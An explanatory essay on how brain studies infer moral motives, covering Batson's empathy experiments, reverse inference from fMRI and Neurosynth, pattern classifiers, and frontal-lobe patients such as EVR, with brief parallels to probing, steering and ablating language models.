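# What brain studies have shown about moral motives, and what follows for reading motives in neural networks

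## What a motive is and how brains and networks are examined

The neuroscience of moral motivation is the study of what happens in the brain when people help others, harm them or fail to care. Its evidence comes mainly from patients with brain damage, people with psychopathy, and brain scans of volunteers who watch someone in pain or share out money. More recently, AI researchers have taken up a related question about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask whether they can identify a goal behind a network's answer from the numbers it computes while producing that answer.

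Two students each watch a stranger receive electric shocks and offer to take the stranger's place, one out of concern for the stranger and the other because the sight is unbearable and they want it to stop. An onlooker couldn't tell their motives apart from the offers alone. If the experimenter then tells both students that they may go home, we would expect the distressed student to withdraw the offer, since leaving can bring relief. The concerned student still has a reason to stay, because leaving does nothing for the stranger.

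A motive is a goal or concern that causes an act and would cause a different act if circumstances changed in the relevant way. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, describe it as a force of some strength that draws a person towards a change they want in the world. If something blocks the direct route, the person looks for another, and the force disappears once they reach the goal. Looking for another route and stopping at the goal matter most to a researcher because they are visible in what the person does.

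### What a motive has to be kept apart from

Motive is most easily confused with behaviour. One act can serve several goals, as the two students show, and a motive may not lead to any act if a stronger one opposes it or there is no way to pursue it. Some helpful behaviour may have no goal behind it, as when a person helps purely out of habit, without aiming to benefit anyone at that moment.

Moral judgment is also separate from motive. It seems that someone can sincerely think they ought to give to famine relief and feel no pull to do so. Motivational internalists, who hold that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, would say that such a person either feels a faint pull or has not really made the judgment. The definition of motive does not settle that dispute.

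Emotion is harder to separate from motive because emotions often produce motives. Batson and Shaw distinguish two emotional responses to a person in need. Personal distress is feeling anxious, upset or disturbed, and empathy is feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender. (Other psychologists use "empathy" to mean sharing another person's feeling, whatever it is.) Both responses can be unpleasant, but they may not both lead to a wish to end the unpleasantness. Experiments are needed to find out whether empathy produces concern for the other person's welfare or only a desire to stop feeling it, since measuring the emotion more accurately won't answer that question.

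Asking people why they helped won't answer the question either. A person may believe their motive was altruistic when it was egoistic, or the other way round. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a short account by researchers in Batson's tradition, adds that people often do not know their ultimate goals or will not reveal them, and that self-reports are especially unreliable for helping because the motive someone reports can bring so much praise or blame.

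### Ultimate and instrumental motives

An ultimate motive is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental motive is a desire for something as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of a person who wants an espresso, believes the best espresso is on Main Street, and therefore wants to go to Main Street. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental and would disappear if the belief changed. Not every desire can be instrumental, because the chain of means has to end in something wanted for its own sake.

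The distressed student does want the shocks to stop, but only as a way to feel better. So finding that someone "wanted to help" reveals little about their motive unless we also know what ultimate goal the helping served. Batson and Shaw define altruism as a motivational state with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare, and egoism as one with the ultimate goal of increasing one's own. A helper can therefore gain from helping and still be altruistic, as long as the gain is a by-product. Pleasure at having helped doesn't prove that pleasure was the aim, because reaching almost any goal is pleasant.

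The two categories also do not cover every motive. A person may help because a principle of justice requires it, and want to uphold that principle for its own sake. A person seeking revenge wants someone harmed, which is not a desire for anyone's welfare.

To find out which of a person's goals is ultimate, researchers need to list the candidate goals beforehand and then change the situation so that the person can reach one without the other. Batson and Shaw illustrate this with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who is well off, and Frank wonders whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. He cannot tell from her behaviour that morning, which is, as they put it, one equation with two unknowns. At lunchtime two tickets arrive from her father, so she can now go to the concert without Frank. If she then walks past him to invite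 John, Frank can conclude that she was after the concert.

### The easy-escape experiments

Batson, Duncan and colleagues applied this reasoning in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). In the first experiment, 44 female students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals as she worked at a task. The video was recorded, and Elaine was an accomplice of the experimenters. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks, and the experimenter asked the watching student whether she would take Elaine's place.

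The team varied two things. To raise or lower empathy, they showed each student a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. To vary escape, they told some students that if they declined they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they could go. If students help only to relieve their own distress, an easy exit should reduce helping whatever their empathy. If empathy produces an ultimate concern for Elaine, the exit should make little difference to those who feel it. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks, with eleven students in each group:

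| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Making escape easy eliminated most of the helping when Elaine was unlike the students, and none of it when she was like them. The groups were tiny (18% is two students), so the exact rates deserve little weight. The pattern is better supported, because Batson's group found it in five of six experiments on escape, which covered two kinds of need and two ways of making escape easy. In the exception, they told students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who reported a good deal of empathy chose to escape when it was easy. Batson had predicted this, reasoning that fear of pain can outweigh a real concern for someone else. That is reasonable, but it means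 that a drop in helping would not by itself have counted against altruism.

One objection is that leaving the room may not end the distress. A student who feels for Elaine might expect to keep thinking about her at home. Helping would then still be the best way to feel better, and both theories would predict the same result. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easily participants thought they could put the victim out of mind. Participants who felt more empathy were still more likely to help when they thought forgetting would be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this result, together with Batson's, as strong evidence against the relief explanation in such situations.

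A rival reading accepts the results but disputes what they mean. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997) that the conditions which raise empathy, such as similarity, closeness and taking someone's perspective, also make people feel at one with the other person. If I see part of myself in Elaine, helping her is partly helping me. In their first study, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative who had just been evicted, and chose how much help they would give from seven increasingly demanding options. They also rated their empathy and their "oneness" with the person, measured partly by choosing from pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. Across three studies, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the analysis took oneness into account.

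The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that choosing overlapping circles does not mean that someone takes another person to be themselves. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is acting for herself because the old woman will be her. Feeling close or similar to Elaine is not the same as taking Elaine to be oneself. Cialdini and colleagues say they mean that identities merge in thought, not that bodies do. This makes their claim more believable but leaves it less clear why the resulting help should count as selfish. The statistics are also hard to interpret because empathy and oneness rise together, and an analysis that holds one constant can favour whichever the researchers measured better.

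Batson's group answered with two experiments in which empathy again appeared to drive helping. In *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?*, Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997) replied that the new experiments had not properly measured the alternatives, and that empathy leads at best to help that requires little of the helper. Cialdini's group had also made a more general objection, which seems right: Batson's group ruled out selfish motives one at a time, each in a different setting, but a motive that has no effect in one setting may still drive helping in another.

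Later replications have had mixed results. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) found clear support for the link between empathy and helping among 680 people online. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated a related 1986 experiment that tested whether people help a lonely stranger to avoid disapproval. Among their 280 undergraduates, those who felt more empathy helped more. But neither instructions to take the stranger's perspective nor a promise of anonymity changed helping significantly, so the evidence that empathy causes helping was weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated.

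The easy-escape experiments make it unlikely that relief from distress explains all the help people give when they feel empathy. They do not establish altruism, because the same results would follow if participants wanted to comply with a norm about helping, or feared that God would punish them for walking out. The experiments' method has lasted best, and it relied on observing behaviour without measuring brain activity.

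### Looking inside a brain

Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI, or fMRI) to infer nerve activity from changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region work harder, more oxygen-rich blood usually flows there, which lowers the local level of haemoglobin without oxygen, and the scanner detects the resulting magnetic change. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, notes that the relation between blood flow and nerve activity is complex, that flow sometimes rises for other reasons, and that producing an image takes many steps of data processing. The response also lags the nerve activity by several seconds, and a single point in the image usually covers hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Researchers typically compare two conditions, such as watching a hand being pricked and watching a hand being touched, and report where the signal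 differs, which gives a correlation between a task and a location in the brain.

A lesion study compares people who have damage to one brain area with people who have other damage or none. If the patients with damage to that area stop doing something that the comparison group still does, the area probably contributed to it. A scan of healthy people cannot show this. But strokes, tumours and injuries rarely keep to one area, and they often cut fibres that connect other areas. Samples are also small, researchers seldom have good measurements of what a patient was like before the damage, and the brain may reorganise afterwards.

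A classifier is a statistical procedure that sorts cases into labelled groups. Researchers record brain activity while volunteers are in known conditions, let the procedure find the pattern that best separates the conditions, and then test it on new recordings. Classifiers can pick up patterns spread over many places, even when no single place is informative on its own. Chandler reports that they have done best on narrow problems, such as identifying which of several kinds of object a person is looking at, and that it is easier to build one for a single person than for a group. A classifier learns only to separate the labelled groups, so if every "concerned" volunteer in the training set was also calm, it may have learned to detect calm.

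Four brain regions come up repeatedly in this research. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the front of the brain, above the eye sockets, and researchers link it to valuing and choosing. The anterior insula is the front part of a patch of cortex folded beneath the temple. It responds to pain, disgust and other bodily feelings. The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner face of each hemisphere and curves round the front of the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves. It is active in pain, in conflict between responses and in effortful control. The ventral striatum sits deep below the cortex towards the front and includes the nucleus accumbens. It is active when people expect or receive rewards. All four regions take part in many other activities, so none is specific to motives.

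### Looking inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and adds its result to the vector. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. The vectors, which researchers call activations, differ with every text and make up the model's internal activity. Recording them is the closest equivalent to an fMRI scan, but a researcher with access to the model gets every number exactly, whereas fMRI measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow.

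A probe is a simple classifier for activations, the counterpart of the brain classifier. To build one for deception, for example, a researcher records a network's activations on texts in which a speaker lies and texts in which the speaker is honest, then finds a direction *w* in the space of activations that separates the two sets. For a new activation *h*, the probe computes *w · h + b*, where *b* is a constant, and a result above zero counts as deception. If the probe sorts new texts well, the activations contain information that distinguishes deceptive texts from honest ones, but the network may not use that information.

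Steering tests whether a model uses a direction *v* in its activations. The researcher adds a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* while the model is running, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*, and observes how the output changes as *α* grows. The nearest brain method is stimulation with an electric current or a magnetic pulse, which is far less precise. If *α* is too large, the model produces garbled text, much as a strong enough current will disrupt almost any brain activity.

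In ablation, the researcher instead removes something from the model and looks for what it no longer does. The researcher can set the output of one component to zero or to its average value, or delete a single direction from the activations (for a *v* of length one, *h* becomes *h − (v · h)v*). This corresponds to a lesion study, but the researcher can choose the damage, undo it, and run the same model on the same text with and without it.

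### Three claims of increasing strength

If one of Batson's students had watched Elaine from inside a brain scanner, and a signal in the student's anterior insula had risen just before the student offered to take the shocks, the weakest claim one could make from that signal is that a certain state, such as distress, was present. That claim requires a signal that usually accompanies distress and seldom occurs without it. The same requirement applies to a probe in a language model.

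A stronger claim is that the state influenced the act. Evidence for this requires changing the state and finding that the rate of offers changes with it. Lesions, stimulation, steering and ablation can all provide such evidence. But a state can influence an act without being its aim. Tiredness, for example, makes people less helpful, but being tired is not their goal in refusing to help. Similarly, the student's distress might have fixed her attention on Elaine and so led to concern for her. The distress would then have helped cause the offer, but relieving it would not have been the student's aim.

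The strongest claim is that the state was the motive, meaning that she offered to take the shocks in order to end her own distress. If so, whether she offers should depend on what would relieve that distress. She should offer when only taking the shocks will calm her, but not when she can leave and forget, even though Elaine's need is the same in both cases.

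## Inferring a mental state from brain activity

In *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, a New York Times article published a year before the 2008 American presidential election, Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007) inferred swing voters' feelings about the leading candidates from their brain activity. They showed ten men and ten women photographs and video clips of the candidates in an fMRI scanner. Voters who had given John Edwards a low rating showed activity in the insula, which the team linked to disgust and other negative feelings, and the team concluded that dislike of Edwards could run deep. Photographs of Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex and another area that the team linked to empathy, so voters apparently felt a connection to him. The anterior cingulate was active in voters who disliked Hillary Clinton, and the team suggested that these voters were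 fighting unacknowledged impulses to like her.

The voters' questionnaires had shown no special connection to Thompson and no liking for Clinton among those who rated her badly. The scans were the only evidence for either claim.

Three days later the newspaper printed *Politics and the Brain* (Aron, Badre and colleagues, 2007), a letter of protest from seventeen neuroscientists. They objected that a brain region typically takes part in many mental states, so activity in one region can't show whether a person is anxious or feels connected to someone. Iacoboni's team had treated amygdala activity as a sign of anxiety, but the amygdala also responds to arousal and to positive emotions. The neuroscientists also complained that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to check it.

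### The faulty argument and how to repair it

One of the seventeen, Russell Poldrack, had already analysed this kind of reasoning. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called it reverse inference and described an "epidemic" of it in brain-imaging papers, his own included. Applied to Edwards, it goes like this:

1. In this study, the insula was active when certain voters looked at Edwards.
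2. In other studies, the insula was active when people felt disgust.
3. Therefore these voters felt disgust when they looked at Edwards.

Inferring disgust from insula activity is a logical error called affirming the consequent. Similarly, a wet lawn does not prove that it rained. The inference would be valid if the insula were active only when people feel disgust, but the earlier studies could not show that because they made a forward inference, producing disgust and looking for the activity that came with it.

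Claims about motives can rest on the same argument. In one study that Poldrack cites, volunteers could punish people who had cheated in an economic game. The dorsal striatum was active when they punished effectively, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. That may well be true, but the dorsal striatum also helps to control movement and habits, so its activity alone does not show that the volunteers enjoyed punishing, let alone that they punished in order to enjoy it.

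Poldrack did not want to ban reverse inference. An invalid argument can still supply some evidence, and he used Bayes' theorem to work out how much. Let *C* mean that the mental process in question is under way and *A* that the brain region is active. Then:

- *P(C)*, the prior, is the probability that the process is under way before anyone looks at the scan.
- *P(A | C)* is the probability that the region is active when the process is under way.
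- *P(A | not C)* is the probability that the region is active when the process is not under way.
- *P(C | A)*, the posterior, is the probability that the process is under way, given that the region is active.

The theorem states that

*P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / ( P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C) )*

The top line is the probability that the process and the activity occur together. The bottom line adds the probability that the activity occurs without the process, which the three-step argument ignores. The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

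*posterior odds = ( P(A | C) / P(A | not C) ) × prior odds*

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor. It measures the region's selectivity, meaning how much more often the region is active when the process occurs than when it does not.

### Broca's area and language

Poldrack tried this out on one of the best-known pairings in neuroscience, language and Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. The BrainMap database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He took a cube of brain 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area and counted how many comparisons had found activity there:

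| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, which is how much activity in the region multiplies the odds that a task involves language. Someone who thought the chance was 50% before seeing the scan would raise it to 69%. Someone who thought it was 10% would raise it to 20%, and should still think that language is probably not involved.

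By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. But a factor of 10 raises a prior of 10% to only 53%. Poldrack points out that priors are usually low, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when their task was not designed to produce the mental process they infer. The task given to the swing voters, for example, was not designed to disgust them.

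An inactive region can be even less informative. Broca's area was inactive in four-fifths of the language comparisons, so finding it inactive lowers a 50% prior that a task involves language only to 47%. Iacoboni and colleagues contrasted Thompson with Rudy Giuliani, whose photographs left the supposed empathy areas "relatively quiet". If those areas behave at all like Broca's area, we can infer almost nothing from this about how voters felt about Giuliani.

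Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with the Bayes factor rising to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and falling to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as researchers usually draw it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so many everyday reverse inferences probably rely on regions that are only weakly selective.

The brain regions that matter most for moral motives are among the least useful for inferring mental states. Poldrack (2011), in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, mapped how often each part of the brain was active across 3,489 studies. The anterior cingulate and the anterior insula were among the most frequently active regions, and the highest rates on the map were above 20%. Bayes' theorem limits how much activity in such a region can raise the probability of a mental state. It gives *P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / P(A)*, where *C* is the mental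 state and *A* is activity in the region. Since *P(A | C)* cannot exceed 1, activity in a region that is active a fifth of the time can multiply the prior by at most five. A 5% prior probability that someone is distressed could then rise to at most 25%, even if distress always activated the region.

Researchers can try to raise the prior probability of a mental state with evidence from behaviour, as Joshua Greene's group did with response times in its studies of moral dilemmas. Estimating how selective a brain region is for a motive is harder, because someone must first have sorted earlier experiments by mental state. The BrainMap database's categories for cognition were as broad as "attention", "memory" and "reasoning". To estimate a region's selectivity for concern rather than personal distress, a researcher would need many studies in which the two had already been separated.

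### What Neurosynth estimates

Poldrack had to define his region and run his searches himself. In 2011 Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced Neurosynth, a free online system that does something similar automatically for thousands of papers. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani's *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the software extracts from each article the locations of brain activity and the terms that appear more than once in every thousand words, such as "pain" or "working memory". For any term and any point in the brain, it then compares how often papers that use the term report activity there with how often other papers do. These two rates stand in for *P(A | C)* and *P(A | not C)*.

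The system therefore uses the words in an article as a rough indicator of the volunteers' mental processes. A paper can use the word "pain" many times because it studies patients with chronic pain, even if the task in the scanner tests memory.

Neurosynth's maps also need a prior, and its developers gave every term the same one, 50%. Yarkoni explains the reason for this choice and its drawback in *Still not selective* (2015). "Pain" appears in about 3.5% of the studies, "memory" in 16% and "motor" in 18%. If the system used those frequencies, the common terms would have the highest probabilities nearly everywhere in the brain, and no pattern of activity would ever point to a rare one. Equal priors make the terms easier to compare, but the resulting percentage for pain applies only to an imaginary literature in which half of all studies are about pain.

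In the map for "pain" with a 50% prior, the probabilities range from about 70% to 90%. With the actual prior of 3.5%, the same data give probabilities of no more than about 20% anywhere in the brain. A Bayes factor of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but it raises 3.5% to only about 10%.

Yarkoni does not think 3.5% is the right prior either. It reflects what researchers choose to study and write about, and people outside scanners may be in pain far more or less often. But anyone who infers a mental state from brain activity has to choose a prior, and that choice usually affects the answer more than the scan does.

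### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

In 2007, Iacoboni's team interpreted activity in the anterior cingulate as inner conflict. *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* (Lieberman and Eisenberger, 2015) used Neurosynth to argue that activity in the upper part of that region, the dACC, is best interpreted as pain. On that view, the activity in voters who disliked Clinton might have reflected pain at seeing her rather than conflicted feelings about her.

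Lieberman and Eisenberger knew about the problem with reverse inference and thought that Neurosynth solved it. They agreed that pain, conflict, effortful control and many other things activate the dACC, but argued that the important question was which of these one could infer from the activity. They tested the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" (how much something stands out) at eight evenly spaced points in the region, against a database of 10,903 studies. The link with pain was statistically significant at seven points, the link with conflict at one, and the links with the other two terms at none. They also noticed that papers mentioning the dACC often report activity just above it, in an area involved in movement. Some of the disagreement about what the dACC does may therefore come from studies of that area.

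Yarkoni, whose software Lieberman and Eisenberger had used, rejected their conclusion. They had compared the terms by z-score, which measures how confident one can be that a link exists, not how probable pain is when the region is active. With enough studies, even a modest link can have a high z-score. Lieberman and Eisenberger had themselves noted that a posterior of 0.82 did not mean an 82% chance, because the calculation assumed a 50% prior. When Yarkoni used the actual frequencies, the probability of "pain" was no higher than 10% in most of the dACC. "Working memory" and "reward" were about as probable as "pain", and "motor" was much more probable.

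In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and colleagues checked one of the seven points that had seemed selective for pain, without relying on word counts. They found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of it and classified the first 240 by hand from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 12% were about pain, half were about cognition, and a fifth were about social or emotional processes. Wager and colleagues added that recordings from individual cells had found only a small minority of dACC neurons to be related to pain.

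Lieberman and Eisenberger also left fear, reward and the control of bodily arousal out of their main comparison with pain, although all three show clear links to the dACC in Neurosynth. They replied that fear and bodily arousal belong to the same family as pain, since the dACC may work as a kind of alarm. They added that they would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in the title. That weaker wording is easier to defend, but if the region responds to pain, fear and anxiety alike, we cannot infer from its activity which of them a person feels.

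In the *Reply to Wager et al* (2016), Lieberman and colleagues called for "posterior probabilities with fair priors". This was reasonable, because the figure of 12% depends on how often researchers choose to study pain. Equal priors are a reasonable way to ask which term the activity favours, but inferring what the person in the scanner is feeling also requires an estimate of how likely pain was beforehand. Pain is far more likely when the experimenter has just pressed something hot against the person's arm than when the person is looking at a photograph of a senator.

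### Comparing two hypotheses, or keeping to one task

In 2014 the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed making these inferences without priors. As Calzavarini and Cevolani summarise his proposal, a researcher should ask only which rival hypothesis makes the observed activity more likely. If a region were active in 60% of people who feel distress at another's pain and in 20% of those who feel concern, activity there would favour distress over concern by a factor of three, however common either feeling is. This method suits experiments like Batson's, which start from a short list of possible motives.

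The method does not give the probability of distress, though, and it leaves out any mental state not on the list. If surprise activated the region in 90% of people, the comparison would still favour distress over concern, and both could be wrong. Philosophers call this choosing the best of a bad lot. Lieberman and Eisenberger ran the same risk by testing pain against only three alternatives.

Florian Hutzler's proposal, also from 2014, keeps the priors but calculates every probability within a single known task. This can make a weak inference much stronger, because most other things that might activate a region do not happen during that task. Poldrack and Yarkoni accept claims of this limited kind in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (2016). For instance, if we already know that someone is reading, a certain pattern of activity may show that they are working out the letters.

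Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis but objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. They usually use it when a task is new and they don't know what to expect, so they have no earlier data from the same task to calculate with. I think this objection applies to the swing voters too. Earlier scans of people known to be disgusted by politicians would have helped a great deal, but there were none.

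### Decoding whole patterns

The philosophers Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan have argued that classifiers avoid the problems with inferring a mental state from activity in a single brain region. A classifier can use a pattern spread over many places, so no single region has to be selective for that state. Its training data come from the same experiment, so researchers don't have to borrow an interpretation from unrelated studies. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf examines this argument and some of the results behind it.

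In one of the best results, Tor Wager's group trained a classifier in 2013 on brain scans of people who felt heat on their skin, from warm to painful. It detected 93% of the painful cases and correctly classified 93% of the others as not painful. Its Bayes factor is therefore about 13, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area. A positive result would raise a 50% prior probability of pain to 93%, and a 10% prior to 60%.

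Those figures hold only where the classifier keeps its accuracy. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) warns that high accuracy usually comes from narrow experiments, and that there is little evidence the learned patterns work in other laboratories, experimental designs or groups of people.

Intentions have been harder to decode than pain. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2013) let volunteers decide freely whether to add or subtract two numbers. A classifier predicted the choice with 59% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, from brain activity four seconds before the volunteers were aware of deciding. The team took this as evidence of an unconscious intention. If the errors were evenly spread between adding and subtracting, each prediction had a Bayes factor of only about 1.4.

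Weiskopf's main objection would apply even to a classifier that never made a mistake. He distinguishes two aims that people tend to confuse, predicting from brain activity that a mental process is under way and finding the activity that carries it out. Doctors can diagnose diabetes from a form of haemoglobin that builds up when blood sugar is high but does not cause the disease. A pattern of brain activity may be just as useful a marker without being part of the process it marks.

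Classifiers are especially likely to find such markers because they use any signal that improves their score. If two tasks call for different hand movements, a classifier can tell them apart from activity in the motor cortex, without using any activity related to the thinking involved. A classifier can also give a region with no relevant information twice the weight of a region that has some. This can happen when the two regions share background noise, because subtracting the uninformative region's activity from the other's removes some of that noise. A map of the weights is therefore a poor guide to where the mental process takes place.

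A classifier's map of which parts of the brain mattered may change when the classifier is retrained. In one study that Weiskopf describes, researchers adjusted a classifier to produce more consistent maps. As the correlation between maps rose from 0 to 0.5, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, so the most accurate version produced the least reliable maps.

Classifiers can also run into the problem that one brain region may have several functions. André Knops and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to tell from activity in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, whether people were moving their eyes left or right. It was correct about 70% of the time. They then applied it unchanged to people doing arithmetic, counting "right" as addition and "left" as subtraction. It identified 61% of the additions and 49% of the subtractions. The researchers concluded that the region contributes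 to both eye movements and arithmetic. If so, the pattern for "right" might reflect an eye movement, an addition or some more general operation that both involve, and the classifier's output doesn't show which.

A classifier for motives could mislead researchers in a similar way if it had learned to detect calm instead of concern. It might sort every volunteer correctly in an experiment where only the concerned volunteers were calm, then fail in one where they were upset.

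Weiskopf suggests that decoding can still be used to find places in the brain worth investigating, and that researchers should then check whether the information there is related to people's behaviour. In one such study, researchers could use activity all along a major visual pathway to decode whether a picture showed something animate, but activity in only some parts of the pathway was related to how quickly people categorised the pictures.

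## Patients who say what is right but do not do it

Until 1975, the man neurologists call EVR had a successful career, a happy marriage and two children. Doctors then found a tumour beneath his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, along with tissue from the lower and inner parts of both lobes, including much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

EVR could still do most of the separate tasks in his job, but not the job as a whole. Damasio, who calls him Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), describes how he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date, size or relevance, or stop sorting and spend the rest of the day reading one of them intelligently. His employer dismissed him, and so did others. He ignored his friends' warnings, put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and a second one lasted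 six months. According to the first report of the case (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985), quoted in Jasser's *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (2017), EVR needed two hours to get ready for work, and shaving and washing his hair could take up a whole day.

Damasio introduced the term "acquired sociopathy" for a marked loss of socially responsible conduct after frontal brain damage that leaves intelligence largely intact. The term makes patients like EVR sound more dangerous than they are. Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that these patients are more likely to hurt themselves than other people.

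### EVR's answers to moral questions

EVR's IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, attention and language were normal. He also did well on a card-sorting test that most people with frontal damage fail. Eslinger asked him about ethical and financial problems, such as whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught. He answered much as the laboratory staff would have.

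Saver and Damasio then gave him five more tasks, which they reported in 1991:

| Ability | Example | EVR's result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of options | How could someone who has broken a spouse's flowerpot prevent an argument? | No worse than the comparison group |
| Considering consequences | A bank teller hands someone too much money. What happens next? | Better than the comparison group |
| Planning towards a social goal | How did a newcomer to the area end up with many friends? | No sign of a problem |
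| Predicting outcomes | Which of three cartoons shows what happens next? | No different from the comparison group |
| Moral reasoning | Should a man steal a drug to save his dying wife? | Between stages 4 and 5 out of 5 |

The last task was a version of Lawrence Kohlberg's moral judgment interview, which scores the reasons people give for their answers. Stage 4 reasoning appeals to social order, and stage 5 to individual rights and a social contract. Damasio cites research suggesting that only 11% of middle-class American men reach the top level by age 36.

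EVR's high score shows that he had the capacity to reason about right and wrong when asked, but it doesn't show his propensity, meaning what he tended to do unasked. Damasio adds that the first four tasks did not require EVR to choose anything, and that in real life each choice brings a response from other people and then a further choice. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, EVR said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

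Damasio calls him a modern Phineas Gage, after the railway foreman in Vermont who survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron bar through his head. The familiar story that Gage changed from a responsible worker into a foul-mouthed drifter is disputed. Loring and Meador quote a local newspaper that found him "in full possession of his reason" soon after the accident. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who spent years tracing the records, argued that Gage later drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years, which would have been difficult for a man as unreliable as the story describes. Damasio concedes that the record does not settle whether Gage's emotions were blunted. Nobody tested his moral judgment either, so his case does little to show whether a person can judge an act right and have no motivation to do it.

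### Pictures, cards and sweating

EVR described the collapse of his life calmly, as though it had happened to someone else. He told Damasio's team that topics that had once stirred strong emotion in him no longer did. To test this, the team measured skin conductance, which is how easily a weak current passes between two electrodes on the skin. It rises when something arouses a person, because the sweat glands release slightly more fluid.

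Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, found that patients with vmPFC damage responded normally to a loud noise, so their sweating mechanism worked. Yang (2019), in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, writes that the patients then viewed two rounds of 40 pictures, ten of which showed disasters, mutilated bodies or nudity. In the first round, they only had to watch. Healthy people responded strongly to those ten pictures, but the patients did not. In a similar experiment that Damasio describes, one patient said without being asked that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him, but that they didn't.

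In the second round, the team asked the patients to describe each picture and say whether they liked it. EVR now reacted to the charged pictures as strongly as healthy people did, and still reacted little to the neutral ones. He could therefore produce the response, but did not when he only looked at the pictures.

Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a healthy person considers an option, the brain revives some of the bodily reaction that followed similar choices in the past, and this marks the option as good or bad. Damage to the vmPFC prevents this, so the patient knows the likely consequences of a bad choice but feels nothing that would steer him away from it.

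His team tested the idea with a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and choose cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, and each card from C and D pays $50, but some cards carry a penalty. In Yang's example, ten cards from A or B pay $1,000 and carry $1,250 in penalties, while ten from C or D pay $500 and carry $250 in penalties. Healthy players usually moved to C and D within the first thirty cards. Patients with vmPFC damage went back to A and B and had to borrow more money. Yet by the end, EVR could say which decks were bad.

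Both the patients and the healthy players sweated after winning or losing. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to sweat before taking a card from a bad deck, but the patients never did. This fits the somatic marker hypothesis well. However, the game tests whether people look after their own interests, and the pictures test whether a sight arouses them. Neither experiment measured whether anyone was motivated to do what they thought morally right.

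### Damage in early childhood

EVR had decades of ordinary moral education before his operation. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (1999), Anderson, Bechara and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal damage dated from early childhood. Surgeons removed a tumour from one of them when he was three months old. He seemed to recover fully, and in his first years at school he had only mild trouble with behaviour and with other children. By nine, he lacked motivation and had little contact with others.

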